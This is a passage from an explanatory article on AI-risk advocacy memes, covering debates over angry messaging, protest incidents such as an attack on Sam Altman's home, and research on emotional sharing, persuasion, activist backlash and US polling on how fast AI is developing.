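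None of these complaints involves Woods, and just_browsing objected to her meme about debunking because it left out the uncertainty. Choosing what to emphasize can mislead people without any false statement. Drew Spartz's "murder" title, for instance, relied on a detail that came from Anthropic's paper.

### Whether to build on public anger

Several of these critics want advocates to be calmer or more careful, but Transformer argues that the advocates' bigger problem has been insularity. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", which is not much easier for an outsider to understand than a shoggoth meme.

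Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers might. McCoy sees these issues as symptoms of the same problem that worries x-risk advocates, which is that a few billionaires and executives are gathering enormous power and nobody can hold them to account. A meme maker who took this advice would post less about AI as a monster and more about the people building it.

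The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement trying to please everyone would end up dropping x-risk, the concern it most needs to keep. Demands that draw a crowd, such as a ban on new data centers, don't necessarily make good policy. Leicht told Transformer that the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. This is close to the PETA worry, with more at stake. Transformer replies that x-risk ranks last among the public's concerns about AI in one poll, so it may not get onto the agenda without allies.

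Anger can also be dangerous. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk, and some Reddit and Instagram users cheered the attack. Transformer suggested that this may be what happens when people warn of a danger before building a movement that gives frightened people something useful to do. It also pointed out that decades of dire climate warnings haven't led to the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalized people. The comparison is mildly reassuring, but a single attack isn't enough to establish whether messages about existential risk caused it, or whether a broader movement would have prevented it.

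A smaller episode shows more clearly how heated language can backfire. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying on a podcast that people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the companies' labs and setting fire to them. Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. He was judged on a few seconds of a podcast that gave him time to explain himself, and memes usually leave much less room for explanation.

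## What experiments and surveys show about emotional messages

Most people arguing about AI-risk memes rely on their own reactions to them. Researchers have tested parts of the argument on far more people, though usually with posts about gun control or Congress instead of AI. Some studies measure whether people share a message, and others measure whether it changes what people think or do. A post can be widely shared without changing either.

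### Which emotional posts people share

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) counted words in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They focused mainly on words that appeared on both their list of moral words and their list of emotional words, such as "hate". Each of these moral-emotional words was associated with about 20% more retweets. The effect multiplies, so a tweet that would otherwise get 100 retweets would get about 120 with one such word and 144 with two. Words that were emotional but not moral were associated with 8% more retweets for climate change and 15% more for same-sex marriage, but no difference for gun control.

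If this carries over to AI, a post accusing companies of gambling with people's lives should spread further than one that just calls the future frightening. But in posts about gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words increased spread more among people who shared the author's politics than among others, which is a drawback for anyone trying to reach strangers.

The finding has also replicated poorly. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, tried the method on six other collections of tweets, on subjects from COVID-19 to Brexit. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six, and one of those results vanished once they added the original study's controls. They also tested a deliberately absurd measure, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. It predicted more sharing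 in four of the six collections and outperformed a simple count of moral-emotional words in five. Many things correlate with sharing in a large enough set of tweets, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that adding an angry word to a post would help it spread.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, repeated the original analysis on 849,266 new messages in a preregistered study and found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. Pooling 27 studies from five labs gave an estimate of 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). Collecting more tweets can't fully establish that the wording causes the sharing, but experiments can test this directly. Brady and Van Bavel (2025), in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, found in experiments that moral-emotional wording affected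 whether people intended to share a message. The effect is therefore probably real, but smaller than it first seemed.

How far emotional messages spread also seems to depend on who gets the blame. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional wording spread widely when a discussion was about individuals. The effect weakened and sometimes reversed when the discussion was about how institutions govern. Advocates can present AI risk either way, as a story about reckless executives or about a race that no single company can safely leave.

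Naming an opponent may matter more than any emotional word. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the other political side, such as a politician's name or "leftist", was associated with 67% higher odds of a share, compared with 10% for each moral-emotional word. The increase for words about the other side was about 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. These posts drew more "angry" reactions but also more "haha" ones, which is roughly the response a mocking meme is meant to get.

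This study is also correlational, and its accounts had partisan followers to rally, which Woods mostly lacks. AI companies also aren't a political party. A meme that mocks an AI executive might get some of the same boost, and one that mocks a politician for blocking regulation would probably get more. Even among partisans, the pattern can shift. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* found that solidarity with one's own side became a better predictor of engagement than before after the attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race in July 2024.

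Yifan Yu's research is the hardest to reconcile with Spartz's theory that anger spreads and anxiety doesn't. *Emotions in Online Content Diffusion* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tracked 387,486 articles as more than six million people shared them on the Chinese network WeChat. Natural disasters make articles more anxious in tone and also make people share them, so a plain correlation could mislead. To avoid this, the researchers predicted each article's tone from the publisher's previous article and from what other publishers were posting around the same time, neither of which should affect the article's spread in any other way. An article one standard deviation higher in anxiety spread to about 1% more people. The same increase in anger went with a 4.9% smaller spread, and in sadness with an 8.2% smaller one.

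Yu's explanation, in Texas McCombs' *Only Some Emotions Help Posts Go Viral*, is that readers may take anxiety as a sign that the writer has thought about something worth passing on, whereas anger can seem irrational. This offers little encouragement to people who warn about AI, because the 1% effect is tiny. One standard deviation of anxiety is also about 24 anxious words, which is more than the total number of words in most memes. The anger result is uncertain too, with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points.

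The platform may also matter. On WeChat, angry articles spread mostly between close contacts. *Weak ties strengthen anger contagion in social media* (2020) found that on Weibo, a Chinese network more like X, anger spread between strangers more easily than joy did. The results for sadness are more consistent, since sad tweets also got fewer retweets on all three topics that Brady and colleagues studied in 2017. A mournful post about the end of humanity will probably spread poorly on either kind of network.

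### What changes people's minds

None of these sharing studies measured whether readers changed their minds. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) came closest to testing memes in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, they showed about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different kinds of news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which concerned them more to begin with.

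This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget the harms AI already causes. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes announced the result with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom", so the researchers were unlikely to be biased in favor of extinction warnings. But the experiments can't rule out distraction in places where attention is scarcer. A newspaper has one front page and a legislature can hold only so many hearings, so extinction could crowd out deepfakes there even if readers can worry about both.

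Like a meme, a headline is short and easy to take in at a glance, but it has no joke or picture. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys in 2022 and 2023 suggested that ordinary news items could make people more likely to name AI as a possible cause of human extinction, at a time when most people hadn't heard much about the subject.

People can worry about extinction without being moved to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk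 fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. That conclusion is too strong, because a forced ranking puts something last even if every message would move people. The ranking also measures what people find compelling, not what they do afterwards. In the study's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own jobs with political action. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which has an interest in how people communicate AI risk, though that isn't a reason to dismiss the ranking.

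The paper's explanation is that people defend themselves against reminders of death and struggle to care about dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The message test didn't check this explanation. If it is right, a joke might get past those defenses, or it might make people feel they needn't take the subject seriously, but none of these experiments tested jokes.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did test whether a remote danger can be made personal. People spent about six minutes writing a story, with an AI's help, about how a distant problem would affect their own lives. The problem was cuts to science funding in one study of 1,007 people and a cyberattack on satellites in another of 894. Compared with reading an expert-written story, writing one made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in the first study and 0.38 in the second. Support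 for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations in the satellite study but only 0.16 in the science funding study.

Woods may be right that AI risk needs to feel more immediate, but feeling it may not change people's views on policy. The researchers had expected a larger shift on satellites because the subject is less polarizing. A meme would probably do worse than either version, since it takes only a few seconds to view and shows everyone the same image.

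The science-funding study offers some hope for outreach to newcomers, because its effect on policy views came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. When AI experts read articles on AI safety for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), their opinions shifted only slightly, and the data were too weak to show that the reading had any effect. The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in subject and method. Still, they seem to lend a little support to Ruthenis's claim that persuasion works best on people who are new to a subject, for which the LessWrong commenter had requested evidence.

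Even a clear change in attitude might be poor evidence of a change in behavior. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people and measured real behavior, such as signing petitions and giving money to charity. The chatbots changed what people did, but the researchers found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behavior. Unlike memes, chatbots can answer objections, so the size of these effects can't be used to estimate the effects of memes. The caution about inferring behavior from attitudes probably does apply to memes. If Woods learned from a survey that one of her memes made people more worried, she still wouldn't know whether it would get anyone to call a senator.

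Someone could test that directly by randomly showing strangers either an AI-risk meme or an unrelated one and counting the calls, but the test would have to be large. In the earlier hypothetical example, 0.5% of the people who took in a post acted on it and 0.3% would have acted anyway. An experiment would need about 16,000 attentive people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a moderate change in how worried people say they are takes only a few hundred per group, which may be one reason researchers so often ask about worry instead.

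### When activism backfires

The PETA comparison raised the possibility that outreach could lose support, not just fail to win it. Two sets of experiments on protest, both involving Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, seem at first to conflict on this point.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements including animal rights and anti-abortion campaigns. People supported a movement less when its protesters did things like block highways or vandalize property. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the movement's central cause less. The researchers attribute this to people seeing such acts as immoral and no longer identifying with the activists.

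*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change. A moderate group gained support when a more radical group was also present. The moderate group was the same in every version, but it looked more reasonable by comparison. This positive radical flank effect came from radical tactics such as property destruction, not from radical demands.

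Both results can be true because they concern support for different groups. If activists smashed the windows of an AI company, the public might think less of them and more of a moderate think tank. The overall effect on support for the cause would depend on the size of each effect and on whether people could tell the groups apart. They may find that hard with AI safety groups, since most people probably couldn't name even one.

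These experiments may not apply to memes. A cartoon of a masked monster doesn't hurt anyone or block a road, so it isn't extreme protest in Feinberg's sense. Some people may see slowing down AI as a radical demand, but radical demands didn't drive the flank effect. John Sherman's remark about setting fire to AI labs is much closer to what the experiments tested. The danger just_browsing described is embarrassment, and someone can find a meme embarrassing without finding it immoral.

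The experiments by Brady and Van Bavel are closer to ordinary posting. When partisans shared messages with moral-emotional language, people saw them as more committed to their own side, but also as less open-minded and less worth talking to for people on the other side. Anyone who shares an angry meme about AI may likewise seem less open-minded and less worth talking to, an effect that share counts don't measure.

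### Whether AI has become a party issue

The wording that helps political posts spread could therefore make opinion on AI risk more polarized, with one party's supporters adopting the warning and the other's rejecting it. By autumn 2026, this hadn't happened on the question of whether AI was developing too quickly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 US adults surveyed on September 24–28 said it was. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About a quarter of all adults thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

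A gap of 22 points is not trivial, and the majority among Republicans is less certain than it looks. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample, but it is larger for any subgroup. If about 800 respondents were Republicans, the margin for them would be around 4.7 points, too wide to rule out an even split.

But a deep party split would need a large group that wanted faster development, and only 8% did. Even if all of them were Republicans, and Republicans made up 40% of adults, they would be only one Republican in five. Neither party had a clear lead in trust on the issue either. Asked which party they trusted more to handle AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

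In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Nearly the same number said so about protecting workers. These results seem at odds with the message test, in which messages about jobs did much better than messages about existential risk. Part of the reason is that AP-NORC let people call everything important, while the message test made them choose. People may also find it easier to support "human control" than to think about extinction.

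The parties differed more over whether the government should prioritize the environment or competition with other countries. A meme about pollution from data centers might spread well but make concern about AI look more Democratic. Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. If Republican voters adopt his view, the gap between the parties over how fast AI should be developed could widen quickly.

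None of this shows that Woods or anyone else was responsible for the 64%. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in their Associated Press story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and that data centers had become prominent in major midterm races. The interviews also began 16 days after the Coxon thread. The question was about speed, so some of the 64% may have been thinking of their jobs or electricity bills rather than extinction.

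In 2024 Woods was already citing polls in which large majorities favored caution on AI, so the memes of the next two years can't have created those majorities. The memes may have made some people care more about a view they already held, but a poll question about whether AI is moving too fast doesn't measure how much people care. To credit the memes with changing opinion, researchers would have to show that it changed more among people who saw them than among similar people who didn't.
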